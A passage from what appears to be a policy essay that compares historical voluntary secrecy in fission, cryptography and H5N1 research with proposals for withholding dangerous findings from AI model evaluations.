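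This secrecy may have slowed Germany down. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. A German team tested graphite that was less pure and got a discouraging result, so the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this probably meant the Allies were working on a bomb. By then the American government was taking over the research, and official secrecy replaced the voluntary system.

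The government wanted secrecy in cryptography, but most researchers did not. In 1978 the NSA had the Patent Office issue a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but dropped it after protests. The agency then sought talks with researchers. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but the author would decide whether to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

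The review arrangement could not bind people who had never joined it. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. By then many cryptographers worked abroad or for companies with products to sell, and the reviews gradually stopped without a formal end.

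The US government was involved in the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu research. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel made up mostly of outside scientists, to review Ron Fouchier's paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team. That December the board advised the two teams and the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The advice wasn't binding, but the teams and journals agreed to delay publication. The journals wanted the government to find a way to give the withheld details to researchers who needed them.

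Nobody broke the agreement by publishing early, but the government did not create a workable way to share the details, partly because of export rules. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favored full publication. After reviewing revised papers and new information, the board reversed its advice in March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, which still needed a Dutch export license. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

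### How closely these cases resemble AI evaluation

These arrangements resemble AI evaluation more closely than classification does. Most of the people involved worked outside government, some were foreign, and they could change the rules quickly without waiting for clearances. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers are also voluntary.

AI companies are in some ways better placed to keep results secret than the physicists of 1939 were. Only a few companies control the most capable AI models, whereas many laboratories could measure neutrons in 1939, and these companies can use contracts to stop employees and outside testers from publishing. But Moonshot or Z.ai, the maker of GLM, could refuse to join a secrecy agreement, as Joliot did. An independent group that tests their public models could then publish the results without breaking a promise.

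AI companies also have weaker reasons to cooperate. The physicists who held back papers in 1940 feared a common enemy, and Breit's committee had no product to sell. AI companies compete with each other and can use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. A voluntary agreement among them would need an outside referee who could see the withheld material and object publicly.

An agreement covering the sample evaluation could still borrow from these cases. The testers could deposit a sealed, dated copy of each withheld finding with the referee, so that they would get credit if someone else published it first. Before the company asks anyone to withhold details, it should set up a way for vetted biologists to see them, because the H5N1 agreement failed without one. It should also announce in advance which kinds of findings it will withhold. If it published biology results for every model and then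 suddenly stopped, an attacker could draw the same kind of conclusion as Flerov did.
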